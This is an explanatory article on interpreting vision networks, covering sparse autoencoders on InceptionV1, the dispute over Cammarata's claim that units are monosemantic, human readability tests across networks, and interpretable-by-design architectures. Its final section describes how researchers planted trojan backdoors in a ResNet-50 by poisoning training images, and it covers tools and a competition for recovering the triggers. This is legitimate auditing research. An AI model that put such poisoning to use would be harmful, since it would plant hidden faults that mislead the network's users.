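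For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained autoencoders on the network's first five layers, up to mixed3b. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as inputs. Most positions in a photograph, such as those in the background, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favouring those with large activations. Gorton looked at photographs from ten evenly spaced bands of each feature's activation to avoid judging the feature only by its extremes.

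The curve detectors were the best test because their preferred orientations had known gaps between them. Gorton repeated the earlier measurement with drawn curves. Some of the autoencoder's features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded most strongly to orientations in the gaps.

Several units with mixed responses also split into simpler features. One in the second layer, which Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorise, split into detectors for colour contrast, fine stripes and brightness gradients in various directions. Another, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

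A third unit in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations, which suggests superposition. Two of its three main features each detected one of the curves, but the third, like the unit itself, detected both. Gorton suspected that this third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. As the penalty grew, the highest activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. Gorton presents all these cases as examples from a very early report and makes no systematic claim about how many units split so neatly.

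### What a successful split can prove

These results show that a layer can contain directions that respond more cleanly than any of its units. This is useful for interpreting the layer, but it doesn't show that the network represents more features than it has units. The researcher chooses how many features an autoencoder has, so a long list of features partly reflects that choice.

Units can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to one another but do not line up with the units. The 45-degree rotation described earlier is an example. It turned a dog unit and a wheel unit into two mixtures, but there were still only two features for two units, and the features did not interfere with each other. An autoencoder could undo that rotation, but its success would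 not be evidence for or against superposition.

The penalty can even split a unit that does one job. Suppose one unit detects V shapes and another detects fur, so a cat's face gives the activations (1, 1) and the front of a car gives (1, 0). Describing the cat with these two units takes a total activation of 2. A single feature pointing along (1, 1) needs only 1.41, so the penalty is lower if the autoencoder learns a "cat face" feature alongside a "car front" feature. An analyst would see the V unit divide into cats and cars and might conclude that it had been polysemantic. The trend in Gorton's double curves therefore has two possible explanations. The larger penalties may have exposed two features that the unit combined, or they may have caused the autoencoder to split a response that the network treats as one.

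The extra curve detectors also have another explanation. An autoencoder can give a separate feature to any curve that falls between two units and activates both. The block of features that covered every orientation suggested that orientation is a continuous quantity. If it is, the number of curve features depends on how finely it is divided. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* argues more generally that networks often do not represent the world as a set of clean, linear directions.

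Showing superposition would require finding later units whose weights recover the overlapping features, as 0.5a + 0.87b does in the example. Gorton's photographs, synthesised pictures and drawn curves show only what a feature responds to. The last block in the study also comes five blocks before the one containing 4e:55.

### The case for the V shape

Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the original evidence for superposition, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026 and called its argument a working hypothesis. He was then working at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. In a passage that the newsletter thezvi quotes, he describes opening the grid of cats and cars he had seen hundreds of times and, for the first time, spending a few seconds asking what one thing the unit might detect. His answer was a V shape, which the pointed face of a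 cat shares with the front of a car seen at an angle.

Other images fit this answer. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the unit also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes push its response the other way. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Cammarata also says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred units that each detect a pose shared by dogs, cars and other objects. As far as he knows, nobody had noticed them before.

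The essay then turns to the one circuit that had served as evidence of superposition, which Cammarata and Olah found in 2019. A car feature in one layer appeared to spread over a set of dog units in the next. They took this for a way of storing the car in units that were seldom in use, so that later units could recover it. Cammarata now writes that "nothing reads that combination". If he is right, the circuit lacks the step that makes superposition useful, because no later unit recovers the car by computing something like 0.5a − 0.87b. The dog units would then not be storing the car at all. Cammarata instead explains its effect on them as ordinary generalisation and composition. For example, a unit for a pose that dogs and cars share could usefully take input from a car detector.

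He adds that he never saw a second circuit of this kind and knows of none in print. This is a fair criticism of how much people relied on the first one, but it is only weak evidence that there are no others, because few people may have looked.

Cammarata attributes most of what still looks polysemantic to what he calls recursive generalization. As training continues, a unit also comes to detect things related to its original target, and can then extend to things related to those. The essay's example is a language-model unit that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata also trained InceptionV1 again in its original design and followed the least readable units he could find, which were spreading into what he calls reasonable, adjacent territory. He attributes the messy upper layers to a fault in the architecture and reports that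 an improved design makes them readable.

Older evidence also fits recursive generalization. When Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet on scenes, units that changed their concept often kept a colour or texture. But the theory mainly explains how a unit got its responses. A series of small steps can lead to a very different response, and someone who knew only that a unit detects "iy" would not predict that it responds to "do it yourself". Predicting such a unit's responses still requires a description with several parts. The theory's advantage over superposition is that it suggests looking for the missing parts close to those already known.

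Cammarata has since softened the wording about 4e:55. The first version described the unit as detecting a V shape instead of cats and cars. In the 30 October revision, according to Head Topics, the unit still detects cats and cars, and the V shape is the feature underlying both. The revised claim leaves open how strongly the unit responds to a V that belongs to neither, or to a cat or car without a V.

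### How other researchers responded

Some early reactions were ecstatic, and one OpenAI employee thought the essay might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history". Interpretability specialists were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He objected that the essay defines a unit with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

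Cammarata anticipates part of this complaint in the essay. He agrees that his percentages depend on what one counts as one thing, but thinks this matters little to the field, and that it is more important to ask why several things share a unit. That reply is effective against superposition, the idea that things share a unit for reasons unrelated to their meaning. It is less useful for predicting what a unit will do next, because a loose description and a strict one lead to different predictions.

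Nanda also worries, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* paraphrases him, that researchers may understand some of what a unit does without being able to guarantee that they have missed nothing. A unit for pointed objects, for example, could play a quite different role when it fires together with another unit. Units would still need to be studied in combination even if Cammarata is right about the V shape. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, its response alone doesn't distinguish them, so later layers have to combine it with others, such as a unit for fur. Reading the units one by one would not show how the network combines them.

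Chris Potts of Stanford and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center were harsher. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) relays their objections from MIT Technology Review. Potts regarded the essay as little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before, though he had written in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the field's success stories were multiplying fast. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said he was not announcing a full solution and that how much combinations of units matter remains an open question.

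Potts's objection is too dismissive of the claims about InceptionV1, which concern a specific unit and which anyone with the weights can check. It better fits the generalisation from InceptionV1 to networks in general. Hilton's objection concerns a different kind of network, since his figure is for the largest current models, whereas Olah's earlier estimate of 30% was for InceptionV1.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of "neuron poles", which count the positive and negative side of each unit separately, have one main job. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the units in GPT-2 XL. The two figures come from different models and use different criteria, and his new estimate for GPT-2 XL is about 70%, from a random sample of 500 units. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable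 Basis*, the essay's technical companion, used written descriptions of units to predict their behaviour. Given a unit's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, as in the earlier "poodle" example, and Tigges and colleagues call some units genuinely polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that units are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. In reply to Goodfire, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many units 23 models need for each token, a word or piece of a word, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a larger number, rising from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 to 286,000 in the largest, so even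 if every unit were readable, there would still be many to read for each token.

### When a broad description explains a unit

The things on almost any list have something in common. Hyperdimensional describes an imaginary unit that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which are manufactured in Italy. That description fits every item, but its author chose it to fit them. It would begin to explain the unit if the unit also responded to Italian spectacles, which are not on the list, and did not respond to a red German sports car.

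The same test is demanding for "V shape" because Vs are common. Suppose that 1,000 photographs out of 100,000 strongly activate 4e:55 and all of them contain a V, so the description fits every example. If 30,000 of the 100,000 photographs contain a V, perhaps in a roof, a collar or a pair of branches, only one in thirty of those strongly activates the unit. Someone who used the description to predict strong activation would usually be wrong. A useful description has to specify how wide the V opens, which way it points, how large it is and whether it must outline an object.

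A vague description is also easy to defend after the fact. The Hindustan Times cites the unit's lack of response to a dobermann's face as evidence that the unit detects "pointy objects". Yet many dobermanns have pointed ears and a tapering muzzle, so a reader who knew only the description might have expected a response. If the unit had responded, the dobermann would have been counted as another pointy object. Someone who thinks the unit does one job can always look for a broader word to describe that job, just as someone who favours superposition can look for another direction.

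Broader labels do not always score higher than narrower ones. In the automatic label search described earlier, "table-based exercise" scored lower than "weightlifting". Labels can also mislead neuroscientists. Binxu Wang, who studies the visual system at Harvard, says in Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons 'want'* that calling a cell a "cat neuron" can be useful but "can also be a trap", because people choose the test images by their own intuitions. Wang and Carlos Ponce instead let the cells' responses shape the test images.

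The flames, the pool table and the bullet train are better evidence that the unit detects a V shape than the cats and cars are, because a unit that detected only cats and cars would not be expected to respond to them. This evidence is strongest if Cammarata had the V shape in mind before he saw these images, as Olah and colleagues had fur in mind before they saw the spoon. But each object also has its own colours, textures and surroundings, so we cannot tell from the photographs whether the unit is responding to those or to the outline.

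An experimenter could distinguish between three descriptions of 4e:55 by changing the outline and the contents independently. The table gives the activations each description predicts, on an invented scale from 0 to 10. The last column is one way to make the revised essay's description precise, with the outline contributing 6 and the details of a cat or car contributing 4.

| Test image | Cats and cars, whatever their shape | Any V shape | A V shape, helped by cat or car details |
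|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face or car front with a V-shaped outline | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The same with the outline rounded | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| A plain grey V | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| A plain grey disc | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three descriptions predict the same result for the first row, which contains the images that started the dispute. The second and third rows would distinguish between them. The experimenter should score cats and cars separately, because rounding the outline might eliminate the unit's response to a cat but not to a car. The unit would then have one job that depends on shape and another that does not, so the description "V shape" would be incomplete.

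Plain drawings would also yield a tuning curve. The experimenter could gradually open a V from a narrow wedge to a straight line, rotate it and blunt its tip, much as the earlier researchers did with arcs and angles. If the unit detects a V, its activation should peak at some opening angle and fall on both sides. A second person, without seeing the activations, could then sort ordinary photographs from every level of the unit's response. They would sort them once by whether they contain a V within the range found with the drawings, and once by whether they show a cat or a car. The better description is the one whose sorting matches the activations more closely, including the weak ones.

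A unit could pass these tests without settling the wider argument about superposition, which is about why things share units. Training networks of the same design from different random weights would help to settle it. If the packing is arbitrary, cats should share a unit with cars in one run and with something else in the next, since the arrows in the example could turn with no ill effect. If cats and cars share a unit because of their shape, other runs should also produce units that group them, though the units' numbers would differ. Recurring pairs alone would not be enough evidence, because cats and cars seldom appear together and a network might pack them into one unit for that reason. Cammarata's account also predicts that these units will respond to the pool tables and flames but not to the round objects, which is a stricter test.

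## Can a network be designed or trained so that it is easier to read?

If a fault in the architecture made InceptionV1's upper layers hard to read, as Cammarata argues, later architectures might have fixed it by accident. Engineers have designed many convolutional networks since 2014, nearly always to raise accuracy. Researchers can test whether these networks are also easier to read by giving people the same task for several of them.

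### Nine networks and one task

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, had two reasons to expect that scale would make networks easier to interpret. A larger network has more units, so if superposition is real, each unit should be less likely to store several features. Networks trained on more images also tend to make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on the features people use.

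They used Borowski and colleagues' task, in which people study strong and weak examples and then choose between two new photographs. They tested nine networks, ranging in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Four others were ResNet-50, a wider version of it, DenseNet-201 and a vision transformer. Two more were versions of ResNet-50 and the transformer trained by the CLIP method on 400 million images instead of the roughly one million in ImageNet. The ninth was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples.

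The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network. They chose a layer first and then a unit within it, because upper layers have more units and would otherwise have dominated the sample. At least 63 online participants per network passed the attention checks and completed 40 main trials each, so about 30 people judged each unit.

When shown photographs as examples, participants answered about 80% of the questions correctly for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. No newer network was easier to read than InceptionV1, and the ConvNeXt and the transformers did slightly worse. The scores were unrelated to the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, or to how closely the networks' decisions resembled people's.

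With synthesised pictures, scores fell as the networks became more accurate. This decline is hard to interpret because researchers had tuned the procedure for making the pictures almost entirely on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted it for each network. They stopped the optimisation according to how strongly the picture activated the unit compared with the unit's normal range, and searched for a strength of the diversity term that gave comparable activations. But they could not reconsider every other choice in the procedure, so the newer networks may have got worse pictures because it suits them less. They made no pictures for the transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method.

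The score of 80% also overstates how easy all nine networks are to read, because the two photographs in each trial came from the extremes of the unit's responses. Zimmermann and colleagues report that people's performance fell sharply when the photographs were less extreme.

### Correct answers without understanding

A participant can sometimes answer correctly by elimination. If the weak examples for a unit show corn and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other photograph is probably the right answer, whatever the unit detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They kept the weak examples but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about its preferred input. Without elimination, participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0%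 for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

The earlier control, in which people saw no examples, could not have revealed this shortcut. The shortcut also differs in size between networks, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but ResNet-50 was only 23 points above its baseline and the transformer about 26. Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses when scores are compared with these baselines.

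A tie seems a better reading. ResNet-50 had less room above its baseline, 40 points against 46.4. If people who did not understand a unit scored at the baseline and everyone else was always right, the share of trials in which they understood it would be

(83 − 60.0) / (100 − 60.0) = 57.5% for ResNet-50

(80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) = 56.9% for the transformer.

The correction therefore lowers the estimate of how well people understand both networks, but it leaves intact the finding that the two hardly differ.

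### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that people cannot solve by elimination. They compared six vision transformers, so their results bear on convolutional networks only indirectly. Two had learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which are networks trained on very large collections for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. The researchers tested features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from each network's final representation, rather than single units. For each of 559 photographs, they picked the three features that mattered most to its classification.

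For every feature, participants saw a picture synthesised with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heat maps showing where in those photographs it was active. Some then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in their own words.

The score for a click depends on how hot that point is compared with the rest of the photograph's heat map. Let p be the share of the map that is no hotter than the clicked point, and m the same share for the map's average heat:

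score = 0.5 p/m if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

If the average heat is at m = 0.7 and the click lands at p = 0.85, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.3 = 0.75. A click at exactly average heat scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance, but random clicks average 0.5 only when m is 0.5. At m = 0.7, they average 0.25 in the cooler 70% of the map and 0.75 in the rest, or 0.40 overall. Features concentrated in a small area usually have a high m, so their scores are slightly too low.

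The descriptions received two scores. Plausibility is how well a description matches the feature's photographs, as scored by a model that compares images with text, with 0.19 as chance. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Network | Click score (× 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
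| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, standard size | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than the supervised network of the same size on every measure except confidence. Part of the gap may come from the choice of features. The researchers selected those that matter for sorting photographs into ImageNet's categories, which is close to what supervised networks learn to do. A person who always clicked on the main object might also do fairly well, because features that matter for classification often lie there.

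Colin and colleagues also conclude that readability is unrelated to performance, but six networks are too few to support that conclusion. With a sample of six, a correlation has to reach about 0.8 in either direction to be significant. Readability's correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, and its correlations with accuracy at outlining objects were between −0.54 and −0.77. These could be due to chance, but they are also what we would expect if better networks were somewhat harder to read.

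What did go with readability was how concentrated a feature's activity is. The researchers measured this on the heat maps with a formula that gives 0 for perfectly even heat and 1 for heat on a single pixel:

H = (√n − S/L) / (√n − 1),

where n is the number of pixels, S the sum of their values and L the square root of the sum of their squares. For four pixels with values of 1, 1, 0 and 0, S is 2 and L is 1.41, so H is 0.59. The networks' average H had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click scores and 0.99 with plausibility. This makes sense, since a feature active only on a dog's ear gives a person something to name, while one active over half the photograph could concern almost anything in it. DINOv3, whose training explicitly favours local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on the clicking task. That is a hint that training can make features easier to read, though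 the two networks differ in other ways too.

### InceptionV1 with a better architecture

Some pairs among the nine networks differ mainly in one respect, such as width or adversarial training, but the oldest and newest designs differ in several. A ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in size, layout and training recipe, so similar readability could result from helpful and harmful changes cancelling out. Cammarata came closer to a controlled experiment on architecture by keeping InceptionV1's size and training data and adding architectural improvements of the kind that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn.

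He and his colleagues had found almost no readable units in the last layer of the original network. In the improved version, he counts 99–100% of that layer's units as "easily interpretable", and he calls the network the first non-trivial one he feels he mostly understands. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. In the small versions a single unit responds to many kinds of car, while the large ones have separate units for particular kinds.

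The range of network sizes is relevant to the dispute over superposition. If a network mixes unrelated things in one unit because it has too few units, shrinking it should make the mixing worse. Coarser categories are a different result, because a unit that responds to all cars still responds to one describable category.

In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata lists five reasons why a unit may lack a good explanation: poor tools, poor explanations made with them, poor learning by the network, recursive generalization and superposition. The retraining was aimed at poor learning. Comparing its result with the verdict on the original's last layer does not isolate the effect of poor learning, because the tools have also improved, and Cammarata himself blames weak tools for part of the old impression. His retraining of the original design is a better comparison. Its upper layers still came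 out messy, which favours his view that the architecture matters.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The figure of 99–100% comes from Cammarata, who built the network, and no independent replication is known. "Easily interpretable" could mean that a person can name a theme after glancing at the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, or that the name also predicts how the unit responds to other photographs. Nanda's complaint that the essay is too generous about what counts as one meaning also applies here. Cammarata says of his figures for language models that the share of units with a single function depends partly on how far into the weak activations one looks. A stricter criterion could lower the 99–100% figure considerably. Cammarata has put the network online for anyone to browse, so others could apply one.

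Neither Cammarata's result nor the study of nine networks found that larger networks are easier or harder to read. The two seem to conflict on design, because the newer networks in that study were no easier to read than InceptionV1, despite years of architectural improvement. But the study could easily have missed the change that Cammarata describes. It sampled InceptionV1's nine blocks about equally, so only about nine of the 84 units came from the last block. If a better design had raised the scores for those units from 60% to 90%, the network's average would have risen by only 30/9, or 3.3 percentage points.

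The task is also lenient towards the units that Cammarata considers a problem. Suppose a unit responds to cats and, for no related reason, to pianos. Its nine strong examples would probably include some of each, so a participant who saw a piano in one of the new photographs would choose it and be right. The unit would score well despite responding to two unrelated things. To compare the two results properly, someone could mix last-layer units from the original and improved designs and ask people to choose between photographs from the middle of each unit's range, without telling them which network the unit came from. If the improved units are easier to understand, people should predict them better.

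### Training on altered images

Another way to change a network is to alter what it learns from. Adversarial training teaches it to give the right label even when someone has tampered with the image. For each photograph x with label y, the computer searches for the small change δ that increases the network's error most, then adjusts the weights w to reduce the error on the altered photograph:

choose w to minimise the average of max E(w, x + δ, y), taken over all changes δ no larger than ε.

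Here E is the error and ε is the limit on the size of the change. The search for δ is gradient ascent on the image, much like feature visualisation, except that the size of the change cannot exceed ε.

An invented example shows why this should affect the pictures. A network has to distinguish class A from class B. Each image has one bold stripe with a value of 1 for class A and −1 for class B, except in 10% of images, where the values are swapped. Each image also has 100 faint pixels, whose values average 0.2 for class A and −0.2 for class B, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. For class A, the sum of these pixels averages 20 with a standard deviation of 10, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by up to 0.4 can shift this sum by 40, which moves its average from 20 to −20. The same attack can only reduce the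 stripe from 1 to 0.6, so the stripe keeps its sign.

| The network relies on | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on altered images | What gradient ascent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 faint pixels | 98% | 2% | 100 scattered pixels, which look like noise |
| The stripe | 90% | 90% | The stripe |

Ordinary training leads the network to use the faint pixels because they are more accurate, whereas adversarial training leads it to use the stripe. A feature visualisation of the adversarially trained network shows the stripe without any blurring or shifting to suppress noise, because noise no longer raises the activation. Real networks are far more complicated, but Zimmermann and colleagues explain that researchers expected robust networks to give cleaner and more coherent pictures for the same reason.

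In the example, a network that doesn't use the faint pixels is also less accurate on ordinary images, falling from 98% to 90%, because those pixels carried real information. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs in practice too, and a larger ε tends to lower it more.

Adversarial training also has a drawback for anyone who wants to understand a network that is already in use, because it produces a different network that relies on different features. In the example, the noisy picture was accurate for the network that uses the faint pixels, and a clear picture of the stripe would be misleading about that network.

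### Giving every unit a class

Some designers build legibility into the architecture instead. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) reviews several such designs before presenting its own. A concept bottleneck network must first predict a list of concepts, such as "has wings", and then base its answer only on that list. The list is readable, but the part of the network that produces it is usually an ordinary black box. B-cos networks weaken a unit's response to inputs that do not line up with its weights. For any one image, the whole network then reduces to a single set of weights on the pixels, which serves as a map of what counted towards each class. Other designs change the training objective so that individual filters specialise in particular classes. One of these, the Class-Specific Gate, assigns filters to classes during training, which Farvardin and Chapman say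 makes it difficult to train.

Their own network, FA-CNN, assigns units to classes from the start. In an ordinary network the order of the units is arbitrary, so unit 14 of one layer has no particular connection with unit 14 of the next. FA-CNN tries to keep each unit's meaning in place from layer to layer, using this rule to calculate the activations X of layer L:

X_L = ReLU( (1 − 1/L) X_(L−1) + (1/L) tanh(F(X_(L−1))) )

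F is the layer's usual convolution, and tanh limits its output to between −1 and 1. In layer 10, for example, a unit's new activation is nine tenths of its previous one, plus or minus at most 0.1. If the previous activation was 0.6, the new one must lie between 0.44 and 0.64. The convolution therefore cannot suddenly replace a unit's content.

At the top, the network averages a fixed group of feature maps for each class and uses no further weights. With 600 maps and 100 classes, the first six maps count only towards the first class, the next six towards the second, and so on. The network then divides each class's average by the sum over all classes to get the final output. With three classes averaging 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the first receives 60%.

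This arrangement makes Grad-CAM almost redundant. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score. Here that gradient is the same positive constant for every map assigned to the class and zero for all the others, so the average of the class's maps equals its Grad-CAM map up to a constant factor. One run of the network produces the maps for all classes.

The constraints reduce accuracy only slightly. The table gives the percentage of validation images that each network classified correctly. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet-100 consists of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. "Simple training" leaves out two common refinements of the training procedure, momentum and weight decay.

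| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA-CNN, simple training | 93.1 | 77.0 | 81.8 |
| The same layers without the constraints, simple training | 93.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| ResNet-18, simple training | 93.6 | 74.0 | 77.7 |
| Best ResNet, standard training | 94.9 | 78.1 | 83.4 |

FA-CNN did better than its unconstrained version on all three datasets and came within two points of the best ResNet. It might come closer with standard training, but results on 100 classes may not hold on all 1,000.

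The proof about Grad-CAM concerns only where the evidence for a class lies in an image, so the maps have the same limits as Grad-CAM. The design also does not require the six units for a class such as "stork" to detect different features. One might detect beaks and another white feathers, or all six might respond to the same mixture of features.

The rule that keeps units in place is also limited because it only restricts how fast an activation can change, and many small changes can add up over 24 layers. In one photograph of a stork, the averaged stork maps were active over the grassy background in the early layers, and the network suppressed the grass only after the ninth layer. Farvardin and Chapman see this as useful information about how much depth the network needs to recognise a stork. But someone who labelled those early units "stork" would predict their responses badly.

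They tested the maps by removing part of each photograph and measuring accuracy. They describe the test as removing the most important pixels first, but they treat high accuracy afterwards as a success, which makes sense only if the least important pixels go first. If so, all the methods did better than removing pixels at random. Two slower methods that cover parts of the image did best when up to 20% of the pixels were missing. FA-CNN's maps did about as well as those two when 40% to 60% were missing, and better than one of them beyond 60%.

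### Better pictures and better predictions

Changing a network can make its units easier to illustrate without making them easier to predict. Zimmermann and colleagues tested the robust ResNet-50 with both synthesised pictures and photographs, which makes it possible to compare the two effects.

Participants who saw synthesised pictures did substantially better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, and significantly better than on every other network except InceptionV1, for which the recipe had been designed. The cleaner pictures therefore helped people to predict which photograph would activate the unit. But photographs were far more helpful, and scores with them hardly differed between the nine networks. Photographs do not depend on gradient ascent, so they are a fairer measure of how predictable the units themselves are. Adversarial training clearly made the robust network's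 synthesised pictures more informative, but there is little sign that it made the units simpler.

How clear a feature seems to people is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In the study of six transformers, participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 scored lowest on both clicking and agreement. Colin and colleagues note that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations.

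Tests with people are slow and expensive, so they are hard to use while designing a network. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore published more than 130,000 responses from their study so that others could develop automatic measures, and proposed that engineers might eventually train networks to score well on these measures. One existing measure replaces the participants with a calculation of how similar photographs look, and Colin and colleagues report that its results correlate with people's.

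If a network were trained directly on a measure of this kind, and the measure used only the photographs that activate a unit most and least, the network's score could improve just because those extremes became more consistent. A unit might respond strongly only to pianos while its weaker responses remained as mixed as before. To prevent this, the measure would need to include photographs from the whole range of a unit's activations.

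## Have these methods found faults in a network?

An engineer deciding whether a network is safe to use needs more than units they can interpret. A practical test of these methods is whether someone who looks inside a network finds a fault that anyone can then confirm by giving the network an image and checking its output. Isolated successes are hard to judge because nobody knows all of a network's faults, so nobody can count the ones a method missed. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting the faults themselves.

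### Twelve planted faults

Researchers planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a fault that makes a network give a particular wrong label when a particular trigger appears in the image. To plant them, the researchers altered a small share of the ImageNet training images and trained the network for two more passes through the data.

| Kind of trojan | Change to the training images | Example | How often the triggers work |
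|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Paste a small picture into one image in 3,000 and change the label | A smiley makes any photograph a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | Redraw one image in 3,000 in the style of another picture and change the label | The look of elephant skin makes any photograph "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Change the label of about one image in 1,500, choosing images that already show a certain object | A fork makes any photograph a "cicada" | 31–43% |

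Half of the patch and style trojans affect only one class. For instance, adding a strawberry to a photograph of a red wolf makes the network label it "goose", but should have no effect on photographs of other classes. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, so a routine accuracy test would hardly have raised suspicion.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 heat-map methods under easy conditions, using photographs that already contained a patch, and measured how well each map matched the patch's position. Most of the methods, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, struggled to beat an ordinary edge detector, and only occlusion beat it consistently. The measure is a little harsh, since a map that marks only the mouth of a smiley patch may be accurate without matching the whole patch. But an engineer who already has such a photograph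 can see the patch and the wrong label without a map.

### Identifying triggers from synthesised pictures

Synthesis has the advantage that it needs no photograph of the trigger. Casper and colleagues compared nine tools, each of which started from the wrong label and looked for images that favour it:

- Four were versions of feature visualisation. They showed either the class unit for the wrong label or the ten units in the layer below that raised it most. Each used either the Fourier coordinates of 2017 or a small network that draws the picture.
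- TABOR is an existing method for reconstructing trojan triggers.
- Three tools synthesise a patch that changes the label when pasted into other photographs. One adjusts the pixels directly, one adjusts the internal activations of an image generator, and one, which was new, retrains the generator to produce a whole range of such patches.
- SNAFUE, also new, replaces synthetic patches with pieces of real photographs.

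A thousand people took part, 100 for each of the nine tools and another 100 who saw the pictures from all of them. For each trojan, they looked at ten pictures per tool and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants using the best single tool answered correctly 49% of the time. Allowing for lucky guesses, they recognised the trigger in about 42% of cases. No tool helped people to identify the four style triggers. If participants only guessed on those, they scored about 67% on the other eight triggers.

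The generator methods and SNAFUE did best. Feature visualisation in Fourier coordinates, the approach behind most of the pictures of InceptionV1, was among the worst. Pictures of internal units also helped less than pictures of the class unit at the network's output. Casper and colleagues think this is because several units detect a trigger together, while each also responds to unrelated things. People scored highest when shown the pictures from all nine tools, though the lead was small enough to be due to chance.

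### The competition

From September 2023 to March 2024, the organisers offered $4,000 for beating the 49% record and another $1,000 for finding each of four secret trojans, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. Jieun Yun and colleagues set a new record by retraining an image generator differently. The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, which produced the labels "lawn mower", "drum", "coho salmon" and "punching bag". Of five entries, two found all four triggers, two found three and one found only the spoon. Four identified the chair, although it produced the wrong label only 17.6% of the time.

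One of the two complete solutions, Angus Nicolson's TextCAVs, used no pictures. It worked as follows:

1. Ask a language model for words related to the ImageNet classes.
2. Use CLIP and one trained layer to convert each word into a direction in the classifier's activations.
3. Multiply that direction by the gradient of a class score. The result estimates how much the score would rise if the activations moved in that direction.
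4. Do the same for a clean network and rank the words by the difference.

Suppose that for the class "drum", "drumstick" scores 0.8 in both networks, while "carrot" scores 0.6 in the faulty network and 0.1 in the clean one. The differences are 0 and 0.5, so "carrot" ranks first.

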